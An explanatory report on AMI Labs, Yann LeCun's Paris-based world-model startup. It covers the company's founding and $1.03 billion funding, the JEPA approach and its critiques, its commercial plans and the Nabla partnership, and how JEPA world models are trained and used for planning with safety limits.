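# AMI Labs' plan to sell world models to industry and robotics

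## What is AMI Labs, and what is a world model?

Advanced Machine Intelligence, or AMI Labs, is an artificial intelligence company headquartered in Paris. It develops world models, which are AI systems that predict how a situation will change, including in response to actions. The computer scientist Yann LeCun chairs the company, and the entrepreneur Alexandre LeBrun is its chief executive. AMI raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, when it was less than three months old. It plans to develop its technology with companies in industry, robotics and healthcare.

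Most of the AI industry builds on large language models (LLMs) such as ChatGPT and Claude, trained mainly to predict the next piece of text. LeCun thinks such models will never cope well with the physical world, and he founded AMI to pursue an alternative he had worked on for years at Meta.

### The founders and the break with Meta

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's nearest equivalent to a Nobel Prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They won it for deep learning, the neural-network technology behind today's AI (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). In 2013 LeCun joined Facebook, now Meta, to found its research laboratory, FAIR. He directed the lab for five years, then was chief AI scientist for seven.

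LeCun is AMI's executive chairman and leaves daily management to LeBrun, a former colleague at Meta. LeCun told MIT Technology Review that he had half hated being a director at FAIR and would keep his professorship at New York University. Smith (2025), in *AI whiz Yann LeCun is already targeting a $3.5 billion valuation*, reported that LeBrun would stay on as chairman and chief AI scientist at Nabla, the French health technology company he founded, and that Nabla would get first access to AMI's models.

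The company's launch announcement, which Cathay Capital, one of its lead investors, posted as *Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) is Enabling the Next AI Revolution* (2026), names four other senior people. Saining Xie is chief science officer, Pascale Fung is chief research and innovation officer, Michael Rabbat is vice president for world models, and Laurent Solly is chief operating officer. The AMI Labs website also lists a seventh person, Min Lin, without a title. The company works in Paris, New York, Montreal and Singapore.

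LeCun told Meta's staff on 19 November 2025 that he would leave at the end of the year, according to a memo described in Bloomberg Law's *Meta AI Pioneer LeCun Announces Exit, Plans New Startup* (2025). In a public post, he said that his research would have uses in many industries, only some of which interested Meta, and that he could do more with it outside the company, according to the paraphrase in exchange4media's *Yann LeCun to Exit Meta After 12-Year Tenure* (2025).

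LeCun was blunter in a *Financial Times* interview, summarised in The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. He called Meta's new recruits "completely LLM-pilled" and said that staying had become "politically difficult". In June 2025 Meta had hired Alexandr Wang, the head of the data company Scale AI, to lead its work on frontier models, which technically made him LeCun's boss. Meta had also closed FAIR's robotics group, which LeCun told MIT Technology Review was a strategic mistake.

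This is one side's account of a quarrel, but the shift in Meta's priorities is documented. *Ex-Meta AI chief Yann LeCun’s AMI raises US$1.03 billion* (Paul and Rooprai, 2026) describes Meta reorganising its AI work around Wang and pushing harder into LLMs, which left LeCun, a prominent critic of LLMs, in an odd position. Meta did not plan to invest in AMI, but the two companies intended to form a partnership, and LeCun has said Meta might become AMI's first customer.

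AMI Labs deliberately chose to be based in Paris. Smith quotes LeCun as saying at a conference in December 2025 that "Silicon Valley is completely hypnotized by the current models of generative AI." LeCun also sees a commercial opening in Europe, where he thinks companies and governments want a frontier AI supplier that is neither American nor Chinese.

### The March 2026 funding round

AMI announced its first funding round on 10 March 2026. It raised $1.03 billion, or about €890 million, at a pre-money valuation of $3.5 billion. Cathay Innovation, Greycroft, Hiro Capital, HV Capital and Jeff Bezos's investment office, Bezos Expeditions, led the round together. Toyota's venture fund, Samsung and Nvidia also invested, and they may want more from AMI than a financial return.

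A pre-money valuation is the value that investors and founders agree to put on a company before the new money goes in. Adding the new money gives the post-money valuation:

$3.50 billion + $1.03 billion = $4.53 billion

Sacra's *AMI Labs* accordingly values the company at about $4.5 billion after the round. If all of the money bought new shares, the new investors own 1.03 / 4.53 of AMI, or roughly 23%. If the $3.5 billion valuation had already included the new money, the same investment would have bought about 29%.

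AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion in its seed round, a startup's first substantial outside funding. This was more than it had planned to raise. In December 2025 Smith reported a target of €500 million, at a valuation of around $3.5 billion. LeCun called the round "probably the largest [seed round] for a European company" (Hawley, 2026, *Yann LeCun's AMI Labs Raises $1.03 Billion to Build Machines*). AMI had no sales to base a valuation on. Investors were paying for the founders, their research programme and the chance that LeCun is right about LLMs, so the valuation is poor evidence that the technology works.

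### What a world model does

Researchers usually trace the idea of a world model to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that people carry a small-scale model of reality in their heads and use it to try out actions before taking them. *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026), an article on the Chinese site Huxiu, covers this history and includes a complaint from the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. She thinks "world model" has become a label for whatever current AI lacks, and that nobody has settled what such a model should represent.

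LeCun's own definition is fairly precise. He gives it in LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation with the Google executive James Manyika. A world model takes the state of the world at one moment, together with an action that someone might take, and predicts the state at the next moment. In symbols:

s(t+1) = f(s(t), a(t))

Here s(t) is the state at time t, a(t) is the action, and f is the model.

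A simple example can show the parts of a world model. A camera is pointed at a glass of water near the edge of a table, and each frame consists of millions of numbers, one or more for every pixel. The model first condenses them into a much shorter list, called a representation. If engineers wrote that list by hand, it might include the glass's distance from the edge, its speed and the amount of water in it. In AMI's systems, training determines what the numbers represent, and a single number may not match anything that has a name.

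The model uses the representation to predict what comes next. If the glass is already tipping, it can predict the fall without knowing anyone's actions. LeCun calls this an unconditional model. Astronomers make the same kind of prediction for planets, which they can observe but not push. An action-conditioned world model also takes an action, a(t), as input. It might predict that the glass will end up on the floor if the action is "push the glass five centimetres to the left", and that it will stay standing on the table if the action is "pull it back ten centimetres".

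The second kind interests AMI because it allows planning. A computer can test many sequences of actions in the model without breaking anything real, compare the predicted results with a goal such as "glass in the middle of the table", and carry out the sequence that comes closest. The same procedure could in principle choose valve settings in a chemical plant or movements for a robot's arm.

Other companies use the term for generative world models, which output scenes that people can look at. Google's Project Genie, for example, generates photorealistic environments from a short prompt and changes them as the user acts. Goldman (2026), in *Why the AI field’s biggest names are betting billions on ‘world models’*, traces many of today's efforts to a 2018 paper by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed letting an AI system practise inside a learned simulation before it acts in the real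 world. AMI shares that aim, but its models do not have to render the simulation.

### Why AMI predicts summaries instead of pixels

AMI's method is the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which LeCun developed at Meta. It differs from a generative model in what it predicts.

To train a generative model, engineers hide or corrupt part of the data and have the model reconstruct all of it. This works very well for text. The model can't be certain which word follows "the glass fell on the", but it can assign a probability to every word because its vocabulary is a finite list. Video has too many possible frames to list. Even a greyscale picture of just 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, has 256^10,000 possible versions, a number about 24,000 digits long. In LeCun and Manyika, LeCun says that no one knows how to compute a useful probability distribution over all possible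 frames. Some researchers have tried cutting video into small patches and treating them like words, but he says this "doesn't work that well".

If the glass does fall, a person can predict that it will break but not where each splinter will land. A generative model still has to produce some arrangement of splinters, and training penalises it for each one it misplaces. Much of its training therefore goes into details that it could not have predicted from the earlier frames.

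A JEPA avoids this by training two neural networks together. An encoder turns each frame into a representation, and a predictor uses the representation of what is available to forecast the representation of what is missing or still to come. Training compares that forecast with the encoder's representation of the actual frame, not with its pixels, so the encoder can drop the positions of the splinters and keep the fact that the glass is broken. But if the encoder gives the same output for every frame, the predictor is always right even though the system has learned nothing. Researchers call this collapse, and preventing it is the main difficulty in training a JEPA.

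LeCun likes to compare the approach with the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates the pressure of a gas (P) to its volume (V), amount (n) and temperature (T). R is a constant. The law predicts pressure well because it leaves out the position and speed of each molecule, which no one could measure.

AMI also gives this reason for choosing JEPA for industrial work. The AMI Labs website describes readings from cameras and other sensors as "continuous, high-dimensional, and noisy", and much of what they contain is unpredictable. LeCun's examples are a jet engine, a steelworks and a chemical plant, each with thousands of sensors. An operator wants to know whether a furnace is about to overheat and doesn't need a forecast of every small change in every reading.

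The website goes further, saying that generative approaches "do not work well" on such data. That is too sweeping if it includes video. Goldman describes several companies whose models already generate video that responds to a user's actions, although generating convincing video is different from reliably controlling a machine. Generating this video is also expensive. One of these companies, Odyssey, needs a whole Nvidia H200 chip, which can cost up to $40,000, for each person using its model. A system that predicts a short list of numbers should need much less computation per prediction.

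JEPA may also discard useful details. A faint vibration that comes before a bearing fails can look a lot like noise, particularly if the training data contain few failures. JEPA's ability to ignore unpredictable detail is a good reason to try it on factory data, but only tests on real equipment can show whether its representation keeps what an operator needs.

### The case against language models, and the reply

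LeCun told MIT Technology Review that LLMs are extremely useful for writing, research and programming. But he rejects the idea that making them larger will produce human-level intelligence, which he called "complete nonsense" in an interview with *WIRED* excerpted in Slashdot's *Yann LeCun Raises $1 Billion To Build AI*. His narrower claim that LLMs are "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world" matters more to AMI's prospective customers.

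In Paris in July 2026, he argued that a young child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). He also objects to how LLMs work. A pure LLM produces one word after another, without predicting what an action would do to the world or searching through alternatives for the one with the best result. Developers can patch the gaps by training it on experts' answers, but those answers can't cover every situation.

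LeCun and others offer suggestive evidence. In a 2024 experiment that 蒋 describes, researchers trained a language model on turn-by-turn directions from New York taxi rides. It gave sensible routes between two points but did badly when they asked for a detour, as if it had learned the directions without learning the map. However, that was a special-purpose model, so the result is weak evidence about the much stronger systems of late 2026. LeCun also points out that a 17-year-old can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while robots need large amounts of human demonstration for each task and struggle when their surroundings change slightly. This shows that today's robots lack something, but not that a JEPA would supply it.

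The main reply to LeCun is that leading companies have largely moved beyond the kind of system he criticizes. Current products combine an LLM with image recognition, computer code and other tools, and some generate many candidate answers and use a second network to pick the best. LeCun concedes most of this. He told MIT Technology Review that the newest systems are no longer pure LLMs and that the LLM may end up coordinating other components. But he regards generating and ranking candidates as a very primitive form of search, and thinks a machine should search among representations of the world instead of strings of words. Semafor makes the more commercial argument that LLMs will remain in use whether or not they lead to superintelligence.

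LLM-based systems have become very good at mathematics, and by late 2026 they had proved major theorems. These results are hard to reconcile with LeCun's broader claims that LLMs cannot really reason or plan, at least if he means to include the systems now built around LLMs.

LeCun and Manyika note that a computer can run a program or check a proof, so an AI system can test its own attempts at programming and mathematics. It can fail thousands of times with little harm and keep the attempt that passes. A robot carrying a glass or a controller running a furnace has no such check before it acts, and a failed attempt may break something.

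## What did AMI Labs say it would sell, to whom and when?

AMI has described its plan in a handful of interviews and on a very short website. It intends to spend its first year on research, then fit its models to the equipment of a few industrial partners, and eventually offer one general model to companies in almost any industry. LeCun and LeBrun have said much more about who the customers might be than about what those customers would be buying.

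### The markets AMI named

On its website, AMI Labs names five fields: industrial process control, automation, wearable devices, robotics and healthcare. The list ends with "and beyond".

Process control means keeping the temperatures, pressures and flows in equipment such as a chemical reactor close to what its operators want. Automation is broader and includes any machine that does a factory or warehouse job without a person guiding each step. LeCun told MIT Technology Review that no existing technique can build a complete model of a plant with thousands of sensors, and that a world model could learn one from the sensor data. Engineers already simulate many parts of such plants, so AMI's advantage would depend largely on how complete its model is.

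LeCun's example of a wearable is a pair of smart glasses that could recognise what the wearer is doing, predict the next step and help with it. Pascale Fung, AMI's chief research and innovation officer, has imagined wearable assistants that help people find their way through the Paris metro or make pastry, according to The French Tech Journal. The buyer would probably be the company that makes the glasses. Meta sells smart glasses, which may be one reason LeCun could picture it as AMI's first customer.

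In robotics, LeCun has mentioned household robots and cars that can drive anywhere without a human. An AMI job posting described models that predict the future state of a system's surroundings and use the predictions to plan "sequences of actions". SiliconANGLE's *Yann LeCun’s new startup AMI Labs raises $1.03B to train world models* (2026), which reported the posting, suggested that a robot might use such a model to prepare parcels.

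AMI hopes to sell to manufacturers, aerospace companies, biomedical firms and pharmaceutical groups, according to *Beyond language*, an article by IBM, which is developing its own world models for industrial equipment. LeCun gave *WIRED* a similar list, in the interview excerpted on Slashdot, and added other industries "that have lots of data". AMI doesn't own this data, so its first customers will also have to supply it. To train a model of a steelworks' furnaces, for example, AMI would need years of readings that only the operator has.

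LeCun gave his broadest description of AMI's product in Gamble's *AI for the Real World*, a friendly interview that identifies AMI as a portfolio company of the investor Zetta. He said AMI was building "generic foundation models" for any situation in which someone needs an intelligent system "to run something physical". A foundation model is a large model that a developer trains once on broad data and then adapts to many uses. LeCun's examples included a factory, a turbojet engine, a human cell and a course of treatment to control a patient's blood sugar.

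A reactor, a pair of glasses and a diabetic patient produce different data, change at different speeds and go wrong in different ways. The product could also vary within one industry. An engine maker might use a world model to improve the design of a part or to decide when an engine in service needs maintenance, and different departments would pay for each use. AMI has named areas where a good general model would be useful, but it hasn't yet said which will get a product first.

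### From a few partners to a universal model

LeCun told *WIRED* that AMI would release its first models quickly, although he didn't expect most people to notice. It would then work with partners such as Toyota and Samsung, both investors in AMI, and learn from them how to apply the technology more widely. Its eventual goal, which he called "very ambitious", was to build a "universal world model", the basis for a generally intelligent system that could help a company in any industry.

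AMI needs to work with partners because a model trained on general video may learn roughly how objects fall and collide, but not how one company's paint line behaves on a humid day. For that, AMI needs the company's sensor records and help from people who understand them. Sacra reported in March 2026 that AMI was still doing fundamental research and planned to train on more video before it began testing applications with industrial partners.

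How much of this work AMI can reuse will decide what sort of business it becomes. Suppose that developing the base model costs F, that adapting it to one customer costs c, and that AMI has n customers. The average cost of serving each of them is then:

F/n + c

If, hypothetically, the base model cost $100 million and each adaptation cost $5 million, the average cost per customer would be $15 million with ten customers and $6 million with a hundred. More customers would lower the average, but never below the $5 million for adaptation. A company that has to charge every customer at least that much is selling engineering projects that only large manufacturers can afford. If adaptation cost $50,000 instead, AMI could sell to thousands of ordinary factories.

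For a universal world model, c is close to zero. Sacra expects AMI to reuse its base models across industries without costs rising in proportion. But it also names Helsing as one of the closest comparisons to AMI. Helsing is a defence technology firm that licenses its software and integrates it into customers' systems. If that comparison is right, much of c will remain.

Gamble reasonably argues that a model that has learned from video how objects fall, touch and spill shouldn't have to learn it again for each new robot, because objects behave the same way whichever robot is handling them. This argument works well for robots that handle similar objects but is less convincing for the whole of AMI's list, since what a model learns from watching cups fall off tables is of little use in predicting a chemical reaction.

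AMI's researchers have been trying JEPA on very different problems. The French Tech Journal's *The AMI Labs Observatory*, a tracking page last updated on 12 October 2026, describes a paper that applies JEPA to financial time series. Its author, Randall Balestriero, is a Brown University professor whom several recent papers list as an AMI researcher. Another paper reports tests of JEPA models for autonomous driving. The Journal interprets the two papers as part of an argument that one framework can serve robotics, finance and driving. That may be true of the training method, but a universal world model requires more. If two companies use the same method but still need separate data, training and engineers, AMI saves much less than "universal" implies.

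### When would sales begin?

LeCun gave the clearest timeline to Agence France-Presse when AMI announced its funding. RTHK published the agency's report as *Ex-Meta AI head moves to 'higher gear for world model'* (2026). He said AMI would concentrate on research and development in its first year. After three to five years, it hoped to have "fairly universal intelligent systems" that could do nearly any job requiring an intelligent machine, from driving to robotics.

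If the timeline starts with the announcement on 10 March 2026, the research year would end in March 2027 and the nearly universal systems would arrive between March 2029 and March 2031.

LeCun gave no date for AMI's first sale. His estimate of three to five years refers to the last and hardest step of the plan, and AMI could sell a much narrower system to a single manufacturer long before that. A first contract in either 2027 or 2030 would be consistent with his public statements. IBM's article, drawing on LeCun's account, describes AMI as a project that begins with fundamental research and could take years to reach commercial applications. Sacra also treats sales as a goal several years away.

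The three-to-five-year date for "fairly universal" systems is more doubtful, and is better understood as an ambition than as an engineering estimate. LeCun told MIT Technology Review soon after he announced the company that AI with human-level intelligence would not come in the next year or two, and that enormous conceptual advances were still missing. Fairly universal systems may fall short of human-level intelligence, but a system that can drive a car, run a robot and handle almost any other task for an intelligent machine is likely to need at least some of the same advances, and nobody can predict when those will come.

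AMI can afford to go without revenue for a while. If it spent its $1.03 billion evenly, it would have about $343 million a year for three years or $206 million a year for five. According to Sacra, it had roughly ten people at launch and aimed for 30 to 50 within six months. Even if each person cost $1 million a year, a staff of 50 would leave about $156 million a year of the five-year budget for computing and everything else. AMI may also have more money than it announced in March. In a July press release, Nabla (2026), LeBrun's health technology company, put the total at more than $1.2 billion, without explaining the difference.

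These calculations assume that AMI stays small. Training a much larger model, or sending engineers to work in dozens of factories, would use up the money sooner. AMI would then need either revenue from customers or a second round of investment, and investors would probably want it to have some customers first.

### What would a customer actually buy?

AMI Labs itself has said little about what it would sell, to whom or when. On its website it offers to build "the future of AI" with industry partners, product developers and academic researchers. It gives no price or licence terms, and the launch notice on its updates page, *Official launch* (2026), adds nothing on the subject.

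AMI has made one commitment, which is to work with academic researchers "via open publications and open source". Open-sourcing software means publishing its code under a licence that lets other people use and change it. For an AI model to be useful to outsiders, the developer usually has to publish its weights too, which are the numbers set during training. AMI hasn't promised to do this for every model. SiliconANGLE, citing a TechCrunch report from the time of the launch, wrote that the company would open-source some of its technology. AMI could do that by publishing its research code while keeping its most valuable models private.

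LeCun made a wider case for openness to MIT Technology Review. He expects AI to become a platform, meaning software on which other companies build products, and he said most platforms end up open source. He considers the growing secrecy of American AI companies a strategic mistake. He also said that many venture capitalists like the open approach, because small startups can't afford to train their own model and take a serious risk if they build on one that another company controls.

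Much of that argument was about chatbots. LeCun wants people to be able to choose among assistants with different languages, values and political leanings, for the same reason that they need a varied press. That reason doesn't apply to software that controls a furnace. A manufacturer would have more practical reasons to prefer an open model. It could run the model on its own computers, keep its production data private and continue using the system if AMI went out of business.

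A manufacturer with good engineers could then download the model, adapt it and pay AMI nothing. Sacra describes a way around this problem. It writes that AMI plans to sell its technology in two forms. One is a hosted API, through which customers send data over the internet to a model on AMI's computers and pay for the answers. The other is a version, possibly open source, that customers can download, adapt and run themselves. Sacra compares this arrangement to an "open-core" business, in which a company gives away a basic product and charges for extras that large customers need. For AMI, these would include adaptation to a particular site, safety features and technical support.

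This plan is best treated as an analyst's account of how AMI could make money, because Sacra doesn't attribute it to any statement by the company, and neither LeCun nor AMI's website describes it. The plan is sensible, though, and may well be AMI's.

The downloadable version would suit AMI's target customers better than the hosted one. Many industrial sites keep their control systems off the internet for security, and a hospital may not be allowed to send patient data to an outside company. A hosted service would be easier to sell to a robotics startup that wants to try a model before committing to it.

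AMI's trademark applications are compatible with either form. The French Tech Journal's *AMI filed for a trademark for “Advanced Machine Intelligence Robotics”* summarises one that covers downloadable software, software that customers rent online, and technical consulting. The application also covers market analysis and professional networking, which AMI has shown no sign of wanting to sell. Companies often draft trademark applications broadly to keep their options open, so these filings are weak evidence of what AMI will sell.

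If AMI follows the sequence LeCun described to *WIRED*, its first income from industry will probably come from joint projects rather than an API or a download. In these projects, a large manufacturer would supply data and perhaps money, and AMI's researchers would build a model for it. Sacra also expects AMI to rely more on partnerships than on a sales force, and it considers the agreement with Nabla the template.

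### The Nabla agreement

Nabla makes an AI scribe, software that listens to a medical consultation and drafts the doctor's notes. Nabla agreed to a partnership with AMI in December 2025, three months before AMI announced its funding. In a July press release, Nabla said the partnership is exclusive and gives it early access to AMI's research, "including emerging world models". The release doesn't define "exclusive". AMI may have agreed not to supply any other medical software company, or Nabla may only see new models before anyone else in its field.

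What AMI gets in return is less clear. In Sacra's view, a partner of this kind provides a real setting in which to use the technology, specialised data and a route to customers. Nabla could provide the route, since it works with more than 190 healthcare organisations and 100,000 clinicians, and supports 40 million patient encounters a year. It is unclear whether AMI can learn from any of those encounters. The press release doesn't mention a payment in either direction or a transfer of patient data, which would require the right legal basis and probably the hospitals' agreement.

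LeBrun runs AMI, which supplies the technology, and also has a large say in whether Nabla, the customer, adopts it. He was Nabla's chief executive before he took the same job at AMI. In July 2026 Nabla appointed Brian Manning, previously president of the health technology company Bamboo Health, to replace him, as Healthcare Dive also reported. LeBrun stayed on as Nabla's executive chairman and chief AI officer, and he continues to lead its long-term AI strategy, model development and product vision.

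LeBrun's ties to both companies have practical advantages. He knows what hospitals complain about, and the companies can try out an unfinished model without months of negotiation. But these ties also make the agreement poor evidence of demand, because an independent buyer would have compared AMI's technology with the alternatives and asked for proof that it worked. Manning now runs Nabla's business as its new chief executive, but LeBrun chairs the company. In an interview published by Nabla, Manning said that it "will benefit greatly" from AMI's work.

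LeBrun's position is also the simplest explanation for why a healthcare company came first in a plan aimed mainly at industry. AMI had no products or sales staff, but its chief executive already had a company with customers.

Nabla had its own reasons to want the deal. Axios (2026) reported in January that AI scribes were quickly becoming a commodity, with buyers seeing little difference between suppliers and choosing largely on price. It described the partnership as a hedge against Abridge, a better-funded rival. LeBrun told Axios that AMI and Nabla wanted to take scribes from "copilots" to full automation. A copilot drafts a note for the doctor to check, while a fully automated system might also book a follow-up test or change a prescription without waiting for approval at each step. LeCun's argument for world models applies to full automation, because software that acts on its own should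 be able to predict the results of its actions.

Sacra also suggests that AMI's models would suit Nabla's plan to build AI agents that the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, could certify. Its reason is that hospitals need "deterministic" support for their decisions, meaning that the same input always produces the same output. This is a weak argument for world models in particular, because engineers can make a language model's output largely repeatable too, and repeatable output can still be wrong. A regulator would want evidence that the predictions are accurate for the patients in question.

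Nabla's current products are also an awkward fit for what AMI is building. They mainly handle medical notes, dictation and billing, which are language tasks that large language models do well, while AMI's models learn mostly from video and sensor readings. AMI's models would make more sense in a system that tracked a patient's blood sugar and tested possible insulin doses in simulation, as LeCun suggested to Gamble. But that would be a new medical product for Nabla and would need its own clinical trials, so other companies could easily put a world model into everyday use before Nabla does, even though it was the first to sign up with AMI.

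### Products, customers and revenue in December 2026

By early December 2026, AMI had no publicly known product on sale and had announced no paying customers or revenue. In June, its updates page still had only one entry, about the launch and funding in March. The French Tech Journal's timeline of the company, as of mid-October, listed hiring, fundraising and a name change, but no sales. AMI may be running private trials, as companies in its position often do, but it hasn't disclosed any.

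AMI has produced a lot of research. On 5 October a team released H-JEPA, a system that plans at several time scales, together with its code. All five authors listed AMI as their affiliation, whereas most earlier papers by AMI's staff had come out of work for previous employers such as Meta. RoboJEPA, a family of models for several types of robot with up to 8 billion parameters, followed the same day. The French Tech Journal fairly describes H-JEPA as "research rather than a product".

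These releases partly fulfil the promise of open source and LeCun's promise to *WIRED* of early models. A manufacturer can learn little from them about what it will be able to use. A company can study published research code for free, but the licence determines whether it may use the code in a commercial product, and someone still has to make the system reliable enough for a factory.

Later in October, AMI signed memoranda of understanding with G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, and Analog, a company G42 has invested in, according to TradeArabia's *G42 and Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs sign MoUs* (2026). The French Tech Journal described their purpose as developing and exploring applications of physical and industrial AI. These memoranda were the nearest thing to an industrial deal, but a memorandum of understanding normally records that two parties intend to work together and rarely obliges either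 to buy anything.

Analog is an interesting partner for AMI because it already works with the operators of physical systems. Sharma (2024) reported in *Abu Dhabi's G42 invests in edge computing and AI start-up Analog* that G42 backed the company at its launch in January 2024. Edge computing means processing data close to the sensors that collect it instead of in a distant data centre. In November 2025, Analog signed a memorandum with Abu Dhabi's Department of Energy to apply its technology to energy and water networks. Analog confusingly also calls this technology a "World Model". In its *Powering Abu Dhabi’s Living World Model* (2025), the term refers to a digital twin, a continuously updated computer copy of a real system. The twin combines data from people, places, sensors and machines.

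The two could complement each other. For example, Analog's digital twin would show the current state of a water network, and an AMI model might predict what would happen if an operator closed a particular valve. Neither company has announced such a project, but it would be a good test of AMI's claims about process control.

The Abu Dhabi connection began with AMI's investors. A $100 million fund set up by the AI company Presight and the investment firm Shorooq invested in the March round, according to Middle East AI News' *Yann LeCun’s AMI joins Presight–Shorooq $100m AI fund*. Shorooq told Inc. Arabia then that AMI was concentrating on its core technology and that partnerships in the region might follow "over time". Those partnerships followed within about seven months, so AMI began looking for industrial partners well before its research year ended.

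AMI has no revenue, but it isn't behind schedule, because it told investors and the press to expect a year of research. After March 2027 that explanation will no longer be enough. The most useful sign of progress would then be a paid contract to use an AMI model on the customer's own equipment, signed by a company that owns no shares in AMI and has no executive in common with it.

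## How would a JEPA-based system run a machine?

A JEPA-based control system would work in a loop. It would condense the latest sensor readings into a representation, use a world model to predict where different actions would lead, carry out the first step of the best plan, and then take new readings and plan again. Factories have used loops like this since the 1970s, with models that engineers write or fit themselves. AMI wants the model to use raw data, including video, to learn which quantities matter and how they change.

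### Training the world model

*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) describes a small JEPA world model that is a good guide to the method because it has few parts. LeCun is one of the paper's five authors. The model learns from recordings of a machine at work, made up of camera frames and the actions taken between them. Nobody has to label the recordings or mark which attempts succeeded. The actions can be clumsy, as long as the recordings cover enough of what the machine can do.

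LeWorldModel's encoder, E, turns a frame x(t) into 192 numbers, and its predictor, P, combines them with the action a(t) to forecast the next representation. The training program compares this forecast with the encoder's output for the next recorded frame:

prediction loss = ‖P(E(x(t)), a(t)) − E(x(t+1))‖²

The double bars with the small 2 mean subtract one list from the other, square each difference and add the squares. If a representation had only two numbers, and the forecast was (0.8, 0.3) when the next frame gave (1.0, 0.2), the loss would be 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.05. Training adjusts both networks slightly to reduce the average loss, repeating this across all the recordings. The predictor also receives a few earlier representations because a single frame doesn't show how fast anything is moving.

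A version for a chemical plant would need an encoder for pressures, flows and temperatures instead of pictures, but it could use the same loss.

Meta's researchers trained an earlier and much larger system, *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), in two stages. They first trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video, with no information about actions. They then froze the encoder and trained a new, action-conditioned predictor on less than 62 hours of robot-arm recordings. Each action was a list of seven numbers giving the change in the hand's position, orientation and grip.

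This arrangement would suit AMI well, because a customer would need to supply only the smaller dataset. For process control, though, AMI would need data other than internet video for the first stage.

A JEPA representation can contain more numbers than the picture it describes. V-JEPA 2 uses 360,448 numbers (16 × 16 × 1,408) for each 256-by-256 frame, which has 196,608 colour values. A JEPA can leave out unpredictable details without making the data smaller, but a compact representation makes planning faster. Maes and colleagues used one to plan in under a second, up to 48 times faster than with a world model built on a large existing image encoder.

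### How to prevent collapse

Training can collapse because the loss is zero if the encoder outputs the same list c for every input: ‖c − c‖² = 0. A tank at 20 °C and a tank at 90 °C would then have identical representations, and no planner could tell them apart.

One way to avoid this collapse is to use an encoder that has already learned to describe images and train only the predictor. Because the encoder no longer changes, it can't collapse, but it also can't learn to represent anything its original training left out, such as a slight change in the colour of molten glass.

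Assran and colleagues trained V-JEPA 2's encoder differently. They kept a copy of the encoder, whose settings were a slowly moving average of the original's, and used it to produce the predictor's targets. Training never adjusted the copy directly, so the system could not simply learn to make the targets easier to predict. This works in practice, but Maes and colleagues note that theorists only partly understand why, since the procedure doesn't in general minimise any well-defined quantity.

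LeWorldModel uses a newer method, SIGReg (sketched isotropic Gaussian regularization), which Randall Balestriero and LeCun introduced in 2025. It adds a penalty to the loss when the representations are too alike. Each frame's representation is a point in a space with 192 dimensions, and SIGReg pushes these points toward a round cloud that is dense in the middle and thins out equally in every direction.

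Checking the shape of a cloud in 192 dimensions is hard, so the program picks 1,024 random directions and looks at how the points spread out along each one. In every direction they should form a bell curve. A standard statistical test scores how far they are from doing so, and SIGReg is the average of those scores. By a theorem of Harald Cramér and Herman Wold, a cloud that gives the right curve in every possible direction must have the right shape overall. A collapsed encoder puts all the points in one place and gets a large penalty. The full loss is:

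total loss = prediction loss + λ × SIGReg

Maes and colleagues set the penalty's weight, λ, to 0.1. It is the only setting in the loss that needs careful tuning, whereas the one earlier JEPA world model that trained its encoder and predictor together from raw images had six. Having only one setting to tune would help a company that has to retrain its model for each new site. But LeWorldModel did worst in the simplest of its four test environments, possibly because SIGReg was forcing simple data to fill a space with many dimensions. Factory data could cause the same problem if the readings from thousands of sensors mostly rise and fall together.

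A JEPA can also pass this test and still lose the information a controller needs most. *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (Toso, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) studies machines that move further and further from their normal state unless something keeps correcting them. One example in the paper is a pole balanced on a moving cart. An industrial example would be a reactor in which heat speeds up the reaction, which then produces more heat.

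Suppose the reactor is 1 degree too hot and the error grows by 20% a minute, while an error in the liquid level halves every minute on its own. An encoder that kept only the level would make prediction very easy, and the level could still vary enough to satisfy SIGReg. Judging by the representation, the reactor would seem to be returning to normal, but after ten minutes the temperature error would be 1.2^10, or about 6.2 degrees.

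Toso and colleagues proved that a JEPA with SIGReg can reach the lowest possible loss in this way, and that no controller could then stabilise the machine from the representation alone. The proof doesn't show that this always happens, but it did happen in both simple systems they used as illustrations, one of them a simplified cart and pole.

To solve this, they added another training task. A third network receives the representations from the start and end of a short period and must predict the actions taken in between. It can succeed only if the encoder has kept whatever those actions changed. The mathematical guarantee covers linear systems, in which effects are proportional to their causes, though the method also helped in simulations of more complicated systems. The guarantee is also limited to what the actions can change within the period, so a crack that grows over months, whatever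 the operator does, could still be missing from the representation.

### How the system plans

To run a machine with a trained world model, engineers have to add a goal, guardrails and a program that searches for good plans. The program looks for a sequence of H actions that solves this problem:

minimise D(ẑ(H), z(goal))

subject to G(ẑ(k)) ≤ limit, for every step k from 1 to H

Here ẑ(k) is the representation the model predicts after k actions, D measures its distance from the goal, and G is a quantity that must stay below a limit, such as temperature or force. The predictor computes each ẑ(k) from the previous one and the next action.

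The guardrails come from *World Models*, LeCun's (2026) slides for a lecture at Brown University, where they apply at every predicted step. AMI Labs also promises on its website that its systems will plan "subject to safety guardrails". The basic planning formulas for LeWorldModel and V-JEPA 2 have no guardrails and only minimise the distance between the last prediction and the goal.

In those systems the goal is a picture of the finished job, which the encoder turns into a representation. A plant operator would instead want to set a temperature, such as 70 °C, and the representation may not contain a single number that stands for temperature. Engineers would have to train another small model to read the temperature out of the representation, for both the goal and the guardrails. Maes and colleagues tried simple readouts of this kind on a simulated task in which a robot pushes a block. The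 correlation with the true value was 0.99 for the block's position but only 0.90 for its angle. Each readout a guardrail relies on is therefore another possible source of error.

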